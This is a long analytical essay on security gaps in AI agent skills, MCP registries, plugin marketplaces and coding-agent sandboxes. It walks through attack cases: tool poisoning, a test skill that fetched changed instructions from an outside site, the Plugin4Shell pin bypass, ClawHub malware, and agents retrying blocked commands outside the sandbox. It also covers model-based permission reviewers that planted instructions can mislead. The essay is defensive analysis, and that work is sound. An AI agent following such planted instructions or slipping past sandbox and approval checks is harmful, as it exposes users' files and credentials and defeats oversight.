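The main argument for leaving limits out is portability. Anthropic says it created skills because agents needed "more composable, scalable, and portable ways" to gain expertise, and according to the Agent Skills home page, authors can build a capability once and use it in several products. The same folder might end up on a laptop, in a container with no personal files, or in a product that has no shell. The format's designers can't know all these environments in advance, and a rule about a user's home folder would make little sense in some of them.

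A text file can't confine a program. A malicious author could request every available permission, so the host would still have to decide what to allow. A small format is also easy to adopt. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified", citing the tool list as one example.

The objection is that a skill's powers then depend on where it runs. They can vary considerably across Anthropic's own products, even without counting the optional sandboxes in coding agents.

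| Host | Documented conditions for a skill's scripts |
|---|---|
| Claude API | A sandboxed container with no network access; no new packages while running |
| Claude.ai | Full, partial or no network access, depending on settings |
| Claude Code | The network access of an ordinary program on the user's computer |
| Microsoft's sample runner | An ordinary local process, with no sandbox |
| Cloudflare's runner | Read-only workspace; no network or other tools unless the developer permits them |

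Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes another arrangement, in which Google places skill folders inside a sandbox that it runs. By contrast, *Building an internal agent* describes adding skills to a company's agents without a sandboxed Python interpreter, so the company's version couldn't offer the bundled Python scripts that Anthropic supports.

These differences make skills less portable than the home page suggests. A skill that downloads a package when it runs, as the scripts guide allows, would fail on the Claude API. It could work in Claude Code, but the downloaded code might also have access to far more than it needs. The skill's author can note in the compatibility field that it needs internet access, but neither host can use that note to set a precise limit.

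OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, writes in a draft list of skill risks that skills run with the host agent's full privileges. That warning is fair for many local agents, but it doesn't apply to every host, as Cloudflare's defaults show.

Kravchenko (2026), in *Skills aren't prompts. They can run code*, accepts the case for portability but calls a sandbox "the precondition for shipping skills". Kravchenko works at Archestra, which builds software for running agents inside companies. Archestra runs scripts in containers with a restricted account and limits on memory, processing and time. It leaves the network on because package installers need it, and its guidance makes deployers responsible for adding a separate network policy. Without that policy, a script may reach internal addresses of the cloud service it runs on.

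Authors could usefully declare a script's limits even though, as the defenders rightly say, only a host can enforce them. "This script needs no network" means the same thing on a laptop and in a container. A precise declaration would save each developer from having to work out what access the script needs. It would also help expose suspicious scripts, such as a file converter that asks for network access and the user's passwords. The format already has a field for tool names, which hosts interpret differently, so differences between hosts aren't a decisive objection to a permissions field.

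Some evidence suggests that a common vocabulary is practical. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of permissions for skills, modelled partly on Android's permissions for phone apps. In a test on 1,260 real skills from a marketplace, the set covered 99.93% of the protected resources the researchers identified, such as files and web services. The skill's author declares permissions in a manifest, and the host translates its own tools into the shared vocabulary and checks each action against the policy. This largely answers the claim that environments differ too much, but it doesn't show that authors would fill in the manifest accurately or that competing hosts would agree to read it.

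SkillGuard gave only partial protection. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in skills, it cut the success rate of attacks that blended into the skill's normal task from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of more obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. The system used about 25% more tokens on average, and agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Pan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to permissions that were too coarse.

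Shell commands are especially hard to cover. Before a command runs, SkillGuard uses a small agent to read it and any script it refers to, and to infer which permissions they need. A model can misread a script, so a host would still benefit from having the operating system block access that the skill was never granted. To enforce limits for individual skills, the host must also be able to trace each action to the skill that caused it. grith says its own product can't do this yet. It can block a file or a connection, but it attributes every action to the Claude session as a whole.

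## The MCP Registry: a catalogue that leaves scanning to others

Neither MCP nor the skill format confines a program once it starts, but a catalogue could keep harmful programs from reaching users. MCP's official catalogue, the MCP Registry, opened as a preview in September 2025. Its maintainers verify who publishes each entry and leave other organisations to inspect the code.

The project began because people had trouble finding servers. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) describes developers scraping project pages on GitHub or copying lists kept by volunteers. In February 2025, MCP's creators asked the teams behind PulseMCP, a directory of servers, and Goose, an open-source agent, to help build a central list (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

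### What an entry contains

According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the registry stores a server's unique name, location, startup instructions, and details such as a description. If the file converter from the earlier example were on npm, its entry would give the npm package's name and version and any settings the host needs to launch it. The converter itself would stay on npm. For a server that runs remotely, the entry gives a web address instead. The Model Context Protocol working group that runs the registry rules out hosting, distributing or executing server code.

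An entry therefore gives a host what it needs to start a program. Its documented contents don't include which files or network addresses the program may use, so the host gets no more help setting those limits than it would from a skill.

The maintainers don't expect most users to consult the registry directly. They want hosts to use aggregators, which are downstream catalogues that copy the registry's entries and may add ratings or security checks. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests copying the entries about once an hour. It uses the term *subregistry* for an aggregator that offers hosts the same programming interface as the official registry.

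However, anyone can read the official registry without logging in. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, a post from a software security company, shows that a client can fetch an entry with one web request. A host's developer can therefore skip the layer where the maintainers expect further checks. Gooding also quotes Anthropic's Mahesh Murag describing an agent that searches the registry, installs an official server and runs the task. A person might then never look at the listing.

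### What the publisher check proves

Each server's name starts with a reversed web address, such as com.example, tied to a domain or a GitHub account. Publishers must prove they control that domain or account before they can use the name.

According to Glama (2026), a directory that reproduces the official requirements, the MCP Registry also checks that publishers control the packages their entries point to. The packages must come from trusted public registries. For a container image, which bundles a program with the software it needs, the MCP Registry looks for a label inside the image that matches the server's name. This stops publishers from listing other people's images as their own.

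According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions of the registry before 1.7.9 skipped the label check when the service storing the image was limiting requests. A publisher could then claim someone else's image. Corgea's *MCP Registry*, a page on this flaw, gives it a low severity score of 3.5 after the maintainers reviewed the report. The low score is understandable, since the flaw didn't let publishers change the image's contents.

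Even when both checks work, they don't show what the code does or whether its publisher is honest. SafeDep notes that typosquatting, or using a name that closely resembles a familiar one, remains a problem. An attacker can pass the check with a lookalike account because they control that account. Control of an account can also change. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that attackers can exploit a catalogue entry that still points to a GitHub account its owner has deleted or changed.

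An attack on npm shows that harmful code can have a genuine origin. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, within six minutes. They exploited weaknesses in the project's automated publishing process rather than stealing passwords, so the packages came through the legitimate build system and carried valid provenance, a signed record of how a package was built. Because that record was accurate, checking it would not have revealed the malicious code, and neither would a check on who controls the package.

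### The written policy on scanning

The registry's maintainers delegate security scanning to others. They say that package registries such as npm and PyPI scan what they host, and that aggregators and marketplaces "can implement additional security checks". Neither statement requires anyone to scan the code, so strictly speaking, the policy makes no one responsible for scanning. The wording in Model Context Protocol's documentation was the same in July 2026 as in May.

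Tadas Antanavicius, one of the maintainers, explained the decision in May 2025. Gooding quotes him as saying that the team was "delegating source-code level concerns to package registries" because the registry would not host source code. The team would consider scanning code after the first version. It also postponed countermeasures against tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Antanavicius acknowledged that a central registry offered some opportunity to improve security.

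Scanning was therefore postponed rather than ruled out, but fourteen months later the registry still left it to others. The working group's charter now covers moderation tools and ways for the community to flag entries. Its six success criteria include uptime and coverage of popular servers, but none measures how well the registry keeps out malicious servers.

Model Context Protocol's maintainers write in their moderation policy that users of the registry's data "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". They promise to remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but warn that they may not have found all of it. They don't remove servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities, so a legitimate server with a vulnerability may stay listed even after the maintainers learn of it.

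The Model Context Protocol's instructions for reporting a malicious server tell users to contact the package registry first and then open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. This order makes sense because removing a server's listing from the MCP Registry leaves its package available. When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark it as "deleted" but normally keep its metadata available, and each aggregator decides whether to drop the entry.

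In the GitHub discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, one participant worried that aggregators would need to check for changes frequently to limit the harm. An aggregator that follows the suggested hourly schedule could list a malicious server for up to an hour after its removal, and one that ignores the status could list it indefinitely. Removing the entry also does not affect copies that users have already installed.

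### What the package registries check

npm now does the scanning that the MCP Registry leaves to it. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* announced automatic scans of newly published packages before anyone can install them. A scan typically takes about five minutes, but can take 15 minutes or more at busy times or for some packages. Depending on the result, npm releases the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Publishers may be able to appeal. The MCP Registry had been open for ten months when GitHub announced the scans.

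GitHub promises only to block "the malware we can detect". Some legitimate packages, such as security tools, contain features that resemble malware. GitHub is starting to require their maintainers to declare this "dual-use" content and include a text file explaining its purpose. Maintainers must also publish through a method that enforces two-factor authentication and keep the declaration in later versions. The declaration helps GitHub's reviewers decide whether to allow a package, but it doesn't restrict the package on a user's machine.

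The MCP documentation lists PyPI and npm as registries that do their own scanning, but doesn't describe PyPI's checks or how quickly they happen. Harmful packages can still get through. SafeDep reports that version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM on PyPI installed a backdoor and a credential stealer. LiteLLM is widely used, so people had reason to examine it.

Some entries in the MCP Registry point to server bundles hosted outside package registries, such as in a project's GitHub releases. Model Context Protocol's maintainers require publishers to provide a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each bundle. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but clients do before installation. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher listed. A malicious file can also match its listed hash, so this check doesn't replace a scan.

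With a remote server, the code stays on the operator's computers, so neither a package registry nor an aggregator can normally inspect it. An aggregator can do little more than test how the server responds. The server can't open files on the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends.

### Why a perfect malware scan would not limit a program

A scanner that identified every malicious package without error would still pass the file converter, because its author is honest. The converter would then run under the user's account with nobody limiting its access, so it could open the user's tax records. If a specially crafted document exploited a bug in the converter, the attacker could gain that access too.

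Whether an action is harmful also depends on what the user wants. A backup program may need to read thousands of files and send them to a remote server, which would be alarming in a file converter. A scanner can reasonably approve the backup program, but it can't detect that a particular user wants to back up only one folder. The host or deployer has to turn that preference into a restriction.

A scanner also could not stop a prompt injection that misuses a harmless program, because the program's code would contain nothing malicious to find. Badlani and Bansal note that neither the marketplace nor the protocol meaningfully limits what an agent can do with the permissions it inherits.

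A catalogue can make restrictions easier to apply. Docker's catalogue, for example, distributes MCP servers as containers. A container can separate a server from most of the user's files, but someone still has to choose which folders, credentials and network connections to give it. If the deployer gives the converter's container access to the whole home folder, the converter can read the tax records again.

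### OX Security's test of eleven marketplaces

The registry's maintainers hope that downstream catalogues will add checks. OX Security tested this by submitting a proof-of-concept server, which it called a "malicious trial balloon", to eleven MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it. In its summary for security leaders, OX Security writes that these nine accepted the server "with no review" and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

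If nine of the eleven marketplaces accepted the server and only GitHub blocked it, the remaining one apparently did neither. The submission might have stayed in a queue or failed for a technical reason, but the cause is unclear from OX's summary, so it would be wrong to count that marketplace as a second successful defence. flyingpenguin claims that no marketplace caught the server, which contradicts OX's own report about GitHub.

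The test is good evidence that getting listed was easy, but weaker evidence about malware detection. A proof of concept may do less than real malware, so a scanner that looks for password theft or known attack code could miss it and still catch some real attacks. It would also help to know whether GitHub blocked the server because of an automated scan, a human reviewer or a rule about eligible publishers, since each provides a different kind of protection.

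OX Security advises users to install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. Its heading for this advice, "Use Official MCP Directories Only", could mislead readers into thinking it means the official MCP Registry. That is a separate catalogue from the GitHub MCP Registry, and its maintainers tell users to expect little or no moderation. OX's summary doesn't name the official registry among the marketplaces it tested.

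### Does the case for a thin catalogue hold up?

The maintainers have a practical reason to keep the registry simple, since it is a community project with limited capacity for moderation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* calls for low maintenance and avoids features that need constant human intervention. An honest warning to users is better than a promise to review every server, because if the maintainers fell behind, users might trust the listings more than they should.

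Keeping the registry simple also avoids repeating work. If npm scans a package before releasing it, a second scan for the same malware may add little. This argument has been stronger since July 2026, but it applies mainly to npm packages. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention tool poisoning, and npm's scans can't cover a remote server's code. If the registry's maintainers checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions, they would fill a gap rather than duplicate npm's work.

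The design principles also rule out rankings and quality judgements, leaving other catalogues to set their own standards. A company might want a short list of servers its security team has approved, while a hobbyist might prefer a larger selection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service*, publishers agree that others may scan their code, which makes it easier for other catalogues to apply their standards. Subregistries can add to each entry the date of a scan and the number of vulnerabilities found.

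GitHub's result in the OX test shows that a stricter catalogue is possible, and the maintainers' policy names GitHub's registry as one that may moderate more thoroughly. But nine marketplaces accepted OX's server, which is a serious problem for a design that relies on downstream checks. OX submitted the server to the marketplaces, so the test doesn't show how they handle entries copied from the official registry. It does show that many marketplaces will list a stranger's server without review when nobody requires it.

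The maintainers' limited capacity is a good reason not to scan every server themselves, but a weaker one for leaving users unable to tell whether anyone else has. Scan results are currently custom data that each subregistry can add in its own format. Catalogues would have to agree on a common field for who scanned a particular version, when, and what they checked, but volunteers wouldn't have to inspect the code. Hosts could then warn users about unscanned servers or refuse to install them.

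## Plugin and skill marketplaces: when reviewed code differs from the code that runs

The MCP Registry leaves scanning to others, but some marketplaces review plugins and skills before listing them. A host may run the code (*run time*) months after the review (*review time*). Even a careful review protects users only if the code is the same at both times, which raises the question of who guarantees that it is.

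A marketplace can identify the code it approved but usually can't see what is installed on a user's machine. The host stores the files but wasn't involved in the review, and the author can often change the code after the review and before installation. In three incidents that became public in 2026, users relied on a guarantee that nobody was enforcing.

### What version pinning promises

A marketplace entry often points the host to a Git repository, a project folder with a recorded change history. The plugin's author normally controls that repository. If the entry for the file converter gave only the repository's address, the author could publish a harmless version, wait for the marketplace to approve it and then replace it with different code.

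The usual defence is *version pinning*, which ties a plugin to one reviewed version. In Git, each saved version is a commit, identified by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents and history. The marketplace reviews one commit and puts its hash in the catalogue. The host should then install only that commit, even if the author publishes newer ones.

GitHub's *cli plugin reference*, the plugin manual for Copilot's command-line version, recommends pinning for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". These are ordinary ways for a repository's owner to change the code an existing name points to. Pinning is optional in Copilot's catalogue format, and GitHub introduced it in pre-release version 1.0.70-0 of the tool.

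A pinned plugin doesn't get the author's security fixes until the marketplace reviews a newer commit and updates the entry. A marketplace with few reviewers could leave users on an old version with known bugs.

### Plugin4Shell: four agents that didn't check the pin

*Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026 by three researchers at the security company AIR, described a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pins. Each agent requested the commit that the marketplace had pinned but did not check that it had received that commit.

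Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent would then report a clean install at the pinned commit, so the user would see nothing wrong. Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way, with the same result.

Constantin describes the missing check as a single line that would compare the files on disk with the pin and stop the installation if they differ. MCP Registry clients are already supposed to check server bundles in a similar way.

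An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the examples of a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account and a repository that has changed hands. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough. AIR reports from its earlier research that repository takeovers had hijacked 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Those are AIR's own numbers, but if they are roughly right, attackers can gain control of a repository without much difficulty.

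AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because once the plugin is installed, the victim doesn't have to do anything for the attack to work. The label fits Claude Code and Codex well, since *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that both update plugins automatically by default. A user who had installed a harmless converter months earlier could have received the malicious version through an automatic update.

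It fits Copilot less well. According to GitHub's documentation, plugins from Copilot's built-in marketplace update automatically at the start of each session in a trusted folder. A marketplace the user has added updates this way only if the user or an administrator opts in. A project's own settings can't turn the feature on, so a downloaded project can't control when its user's plugins change.

AIR oversells the finding in places. It calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", although OX Security had described its MCP findings in similar terms five months earlier. The "millions of agents" in AIR's title ran the vulnerable software. AIR's working demonstrations prove that the swap was possible, but they don't show how many people it happened to.

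The flaw still deserved attention because it defeated pinning, so even companies that took that precaution were exposed. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* included it among flaws that researchers consider an immediate risk to businesses.

### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

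| Agent | Response | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
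| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the tool | A move of consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Anthropic was the fastest to release a fix, but none of the release's nine notes described the pin check. They covered matters such as dropped connections and scrolling. As Digital Matters points out, people who read release notes to decide when to update had no way to know that this version mattered. The version number comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed it.

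Leaving Anthropic's fix out of the notes in June was defensible, because the other three agents still had the same flaw and an explanation could have led attackers to them. That reason no longer applied once AIR had published the details, yet ten days later the notes still did not mention the fix.

None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and nobody had assigned a CVE number, according to reporting by The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. Digital Matters found neither when it checked later that month. Many companies use CVE numbers to identify software that needs an urgent update, so they can easily miss a flaw without one. OpenAI's changelog entry was brief, but a security team could at least have found it.

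GitHub's position is the most awkward. GitHub promised in its manual that changes to the repository wouldn't affect a pinned install, but AIR had reported that Copilot didn't make the check that promise depended on. The promise was still in the manual in October.

Google's decision is easier to understand, since few companies want to maintain a product they are retiring. But Google is retiring Gemini CLI only for most users. Those who keep it will still have the flaw, and the fix for them is to switch to another tool.

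### Who held the guarantee behind the pin

A pin only records what the marketplace approved, although companies that pinned their plugins thought the pin and the marketplace's review together guaranteed what would run. The host downloads the files, so the host has to compare them with that record. GitHub's manual comes close to making Copilot responsible for this check, so this is a responsibility gap of the second kind, in which a safeguard has an owner but is not enforced.

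Anthropic and OpenAI closed the gap in their own products. AIR argues that no marketplace could have closed it fully. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting services, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support, and Gemini CLI would still be vulnerable.

AIR has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and it states that companies using them were not affected. That seems to conflict with the claim that a marketplace can't solve the problem. The two statements could both be true if AIR's products check the code at some other point on its way to the user, but prospective customers have reason to ask where.

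The argument holds even without AIR's products. If the host never checks the code it receives, better review upstream can't help. Each host's maker therefore has to add the check separately, and a marketplace that serves several hosts can't easily tell which of its users have that check.

### A test skill whose instructions lived elsewhere

A correctly verified pin locks the files in a plugin or skill, but not anything those files tell the agent to fetch. AIR demonstrated this weakness three months before Plugin4Shell, in an experiment it published on 22 June 2026.

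AIR's researchers wrote a skill and advertised it as a way to build a landing page for a user's brand after a short interview. They said it worked with a real Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the experiment in September and found no malicious code in the skill's file. The file directed the agent to setup documentation on an outside website, as many legitimate skills do. The address looked like the Google tool's, but AIR controlled it.

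A reviewer who opened the page would have seen whatever AIR was showing that day. AIR changed the content after the skill passed review. An agent that ran the skill later would read the new version and treat it as part of its instructions. The skill's text could stay identical while the agent's behavior changed completely.

Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR placed a fake skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The payload was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

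### What the September reconstruction could confirm

Hoppe separated AIR's claims from what the public record shows. The skill was in a public collection of agent plugins on GitHub, where Hoppe could read the original submission, the reviewer's response and the file itself. The file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed what it was.

This is good evidence for the most important part of the story, that an open-source project reviewed and accepted a skill whose file points to a site that isn't Google's. But GitHub's records of the submission don't show how many agents later loaded the skill. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, as does the claim that the skill took less than an hour to prepare.

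AIR's own description of the result has also become stronger. In June, Constantin reported that the skill had "reached" the agents. By September, AIR was writing that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The later wording better describes what AIR might have achieved than what it did, because an agent that follows an outsider's instructions could probably have done much worse than hand over an email address.

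As Hoppe notes, AIR sells security products, and the experiment advertises the need for them. Hoppe concludes that people should write their own skills. This is safe advice, but following it would remove much of the reason for having a shared format. Agentic.Schule, which published the article, offers training in building with agents.

Hoppe also argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack. That is true of scanners that look only for harmful code, because there was none to find. A scanner could still warn that a skill takes instructions from an outside page, or that a link to a well-known product leads to an unfamiliar address. But legitimate skills often refer to online documentation. If a marketplace rejected every skill that did so, it would have few left to offer, and if it only displayed a warning, users would soon learn to ignore it.

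People who installed the skill had reason to think that the reviewers and scanners vouched for its behaviour, but these checks covered only a file. At run time, whoever controlled the website decided what the agent would read, and only the host could stop the agent from acting on it. Hoppe considers the user to have given permission at installation, but this depends on the host. A host that asks before each shell command would still have shown a prompt, although a user setting up a design tool might well have approved it.

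A patch like the ones for Plugin4Shell could not fix this, because the agents were designed to follow a skill's instructions and had done so. Deleting the file would remove one example, but other authors could still use the same method.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

AIR's payload was harmless, but criminals had already used a similar approach on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, which is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded many skills whose instructions led to a program that stole information. According to Trent, the program targeted browser passwords, stored keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

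*Your AI Coding Assistant Has CI/CD Privileges and None of the Controls*, a post by the security vendor Pixee, describes 12% of ClawHub in February 2026 as "outright malware". The figure matches an audit by Koi Security, which examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent and classed 341 as malicious. Koi attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be a single campaign.

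Given that concentration, the 12% mostly reflects how hard one group worked and how few barriers it faced, rather than the share of skill authors who were criminals. A single group can upload hundreds of near-copies in a few days.

Other counts differ widely. Trent cites a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, with one attacker responsible for more than half. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. Snyk's figure is close to Koi's but includes exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave in by accident. None of these figures alone gives a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they cover different collections and dates and use different definitions.

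Before the campaign, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, and it became available without inspection. Some users may have taken a listing in the agent's own marketplace as a sign of approval, but nobody had approved the skills, and nobody was responsible for reviewing them.

OpenClaw's maintainers began their fix by letting signed-in users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. This helps later visitors, but a program that steals passwords can take them before its first victim suspects anything. It also lets a small group of users hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

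In February, OpenClaw added scans by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. ClawHub blocks skills that the service flags as malicious, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scans were not a complete solution and could miss cleverly hidden instructions to the model.

The daily scan is the most interesting of these measures because it repeats the review after publication. If an author changes a skill's own files, the next scan may catch the change within a day. The scan protects much less against changes on an outside website, which can show one page to the scanner and a different one to an agent later that day. AIR's June experiment relied on this kind of change.

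### Moving the check closer to run time

For files, the host can fix this by checking them against the pin, which takes little work and is well understood. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates wherever a host doesn't complete that check. This makes sense for Copilot users who depend on pins, though they have to remember to install the plugin author's security fixes themselves.

Even a correct check at installation covers only that moment. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that adds startup commands to Claude Code's settings. These settings are stored outside the package that delivered the malware, so the commands can remain after the package is removed. A plugin could therefore match its pin while other code starts alongside it in every session. Some changes after installation are legitimate. GitHub documents that a plugin in a local marketplace folder loads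 directly from that folder, so developers can edit it and see the result in their next session.

Content outside the skill's folder is harder to control. A marketplace could require authors to put all documentation inside the folder, where reviewers can read it and pinning prevents it from changing. That would have exposed AIR's test skill or made it ineffective. But authors have good reasons to link to outside pages, especially when a tool is new and its setup changes every few weeks. A copy made in June might give an agent the wrong instructions by September, and each correction would need another review.

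Digital Matters advises organisations to restrict who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to. GitHub lets administrators lock a plugin or marketplace by policy so that employees can't redirect it on their own machines. These measures reduce the number of strangers a company relies on, but an attacker can still take over a trusted author's account.

Because no review can cover everything an agent will read or load later, Trent also recommends treating the agent as untrusted code and running it with fewer privileges, in a container or sandbox. A sandbox without network access would have kept AIR's skill from reaching its outside page, but it would also have blocked every legitimate skill that needs to fetch current documentation, so somebody would still have to decide which addresses to allow.

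## Coding agents: which code the built-in sandbox covers

Several coding agents come with a sandbox. These agents run shell commands that the model issues, but they also start local MCP servers, hooks and any programs that come with plugins. Claude Code's sandbox confines only the shell commands, though a user who turns it on could easily assume that it confines all of these programs.

### Coverage in Claude Code and Codex

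Anthropic lists what Claude Code's sandbox does not cover. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains in detail how Codex confines commands, but not whether the same limits apply to MCP servers, hooks or plugins. In the table, "not stated" means neither this guide nor OpenAI's shorter introduction to the sandbox made this clear as of May and June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
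| On by default | No | Yes |
| Shell commands | Covered, except on native Windows | Covered |
| Child processes of those commands | Covered | Network rules cover them; file limits stated only for commands that Codex starts |
| Built-in file tools | Not covered; permission rules apply | Covered |
| Local MCP servers | Not covered | Not stated |
| Hooks | Command hooks not covered | Not stated |
| Plugins | Plugin monitors not covered; other parts not listed separately | Not stated |

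Suppose a user switches on Claude Code's sandbox and installs the file converter from the earlier example. If the converter is a skill, the agent runs its script as a shell command, which the operating system restricts, but if it is a local MCP server, the same code runs with the user's full access. Whether the sandbox applies therefore depends on how the author packaged the converter, and the user may not know that the author had a choice.

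Anthropic acknowledges this and offers a workaround. Its separate sandbox runtime, on which the built-in sandbox is based, can enclose the whole Claude Code process, which Anthropic says includes file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic rates the setup effort as "low". It also says the runtime can wrap a single MCP server, so the company already supplies a way to confine a local server. Anthropic probably left servers out of the simpler option partly for compatibility, since many of them need credentials or a network connection and would stop working under strict limits.

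Codex is harder to assess. OpenAI always requires approval for calls to MCP tools labeled destructive. This controls the call, whereas a sandbox would control the server's process, which can act as soon as it starts. The label also comes from the tool itself, so the rule helps when a tool that deletes files is labeled accurately but does little when the label is false. OpenAI says hooks bundled with plugins go through the same trust review as other hooks outside an administrator's control. That review determines whether a hook runs but leaves open what it can access afterwards.

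OpenAI may well restrict the servers and hooks that Codex runs, but a company that wants to rely on such a restriction would have to test it or ask OpenAI. The company would also have little to cite if a later version behaved differently.

Sandbox coverage differs between coding agents. As noted earlier, VS Code users on macOS and Linux can sandbox a local MCP server, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records that Google's Gemini CLI also has a sandbox, but its comparison of agents does not cover which processes each sandbox confines.

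### What a sandboxed command can still do

By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. The converter's script could therefore open the user's tax records. Sending them anywhere would be harder, because the list of allowed domains starts empty and a command normally needs approval to contact a new one.

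Users can block reading too, but they have to name the files or turn on a broader setting, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect. By default, Codex also limits writing to the current workspace and turns off network access.

The sandbox can also be off when the user thinks it is on. If it can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. An administrator can use managed settings to make Claude Code refuse to start in that case, to require the sandbox for every developer, and to stop the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it. A company with a security team can therefore enforce a safeguard that Anthropic leaves optional, while someone working alone has to find out about these settings themselves.

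Both companies guard against code that tries to escape the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from editing the agent's settings files. Anthropic explains that a command that could edit them could add a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI similarly makes Codex's settings folder read-only when it is inside the workspace. These rules are well designed against a hostile command, but they don't help with a server that the user installed in the ordinary way, which in Claude Code starts outside the sandbox.

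### Approval prompts and the person who answers them

The approval prompt is the main safeguard for code that the sandbox doesn't cover and for anything that needs to leave the sandbox. The host pauses before an action so that a person can approve or reject it.

Asking the user for permission works reasonably well when the request shows what will happen, as with deleting a named folder, but it works badly for running programs. A prompt to run a document converter might show the script's name and the document's path, but not that the script also searches for passwords. Claude Code decides on permission from the text of a command, and Anthropic acknowledges that an allowed command may do "more than its name suggests".

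Anthropic and OpenAI also present the sandbox as a remedy for what both call "approval fatigue". Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. Codex can work within its workspace without asking about each routine command. Claude Code has a mode that automatically approves most commands as long as they run inside the sandbox.

Fewer prompts should let users give each one more attention, but those that remain are often the hardest to judge because they appear when the agent tries to cross the sandbox boundary. In Claude Code, when a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside. The user learns that something failed and that approving the request might fix it. Someone waiting for a folder of PDFs has a good reason to approve and little information to help them decide whether to refuse.

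An earlier approval can also apply more broadly than the user intended. If a user has allowed Claude Code to run a command without asking, the same rule lets it retry that command outside the sandbox without a prompt. The user may have allowed the command because the sandbox confined it. Anthropic lets users add a rule that restores the prompt, or disable such retries.

Network prompts have a similar weakness. When a sandboxed command contacts a new domain, the user can allow that domain for the rest of the session. By default, Claude Code checks only the domain name, not the contents of the encrypted traffic. If the user approves a file-sharing service so that the agent can download a template, a later command could also upload documents there.

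Both companies now offer the option of having a model assess requests instead of the user. In Codex, OpenAI has a reviewer agent look for attempts to leak data, probe for credentials, weaken security settings or destroy things. The agent refuses the most serious requests, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier model for a similar purpose.

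Using a model to review requests avoids user fatigue, and the model may recognise a suspicious command that the user doesn't understand. However, Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. A planted instruction that has misled the agent might therefore also reach the reviewer, in the agent's own words. Codex's reviewer also checks only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't replace a well-chosen sandbox boundary.

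Codex can log each approval decision and whether it came from the user or from a setting. OpenAI feeds these logs to an AI system that helps its security team distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from real threats. For everyone else, log export is off by default.

The host enforces prompts by waiting for a reply. But prompts make the user responsible for a judgement that the host, the code's author or a security team could often make better.

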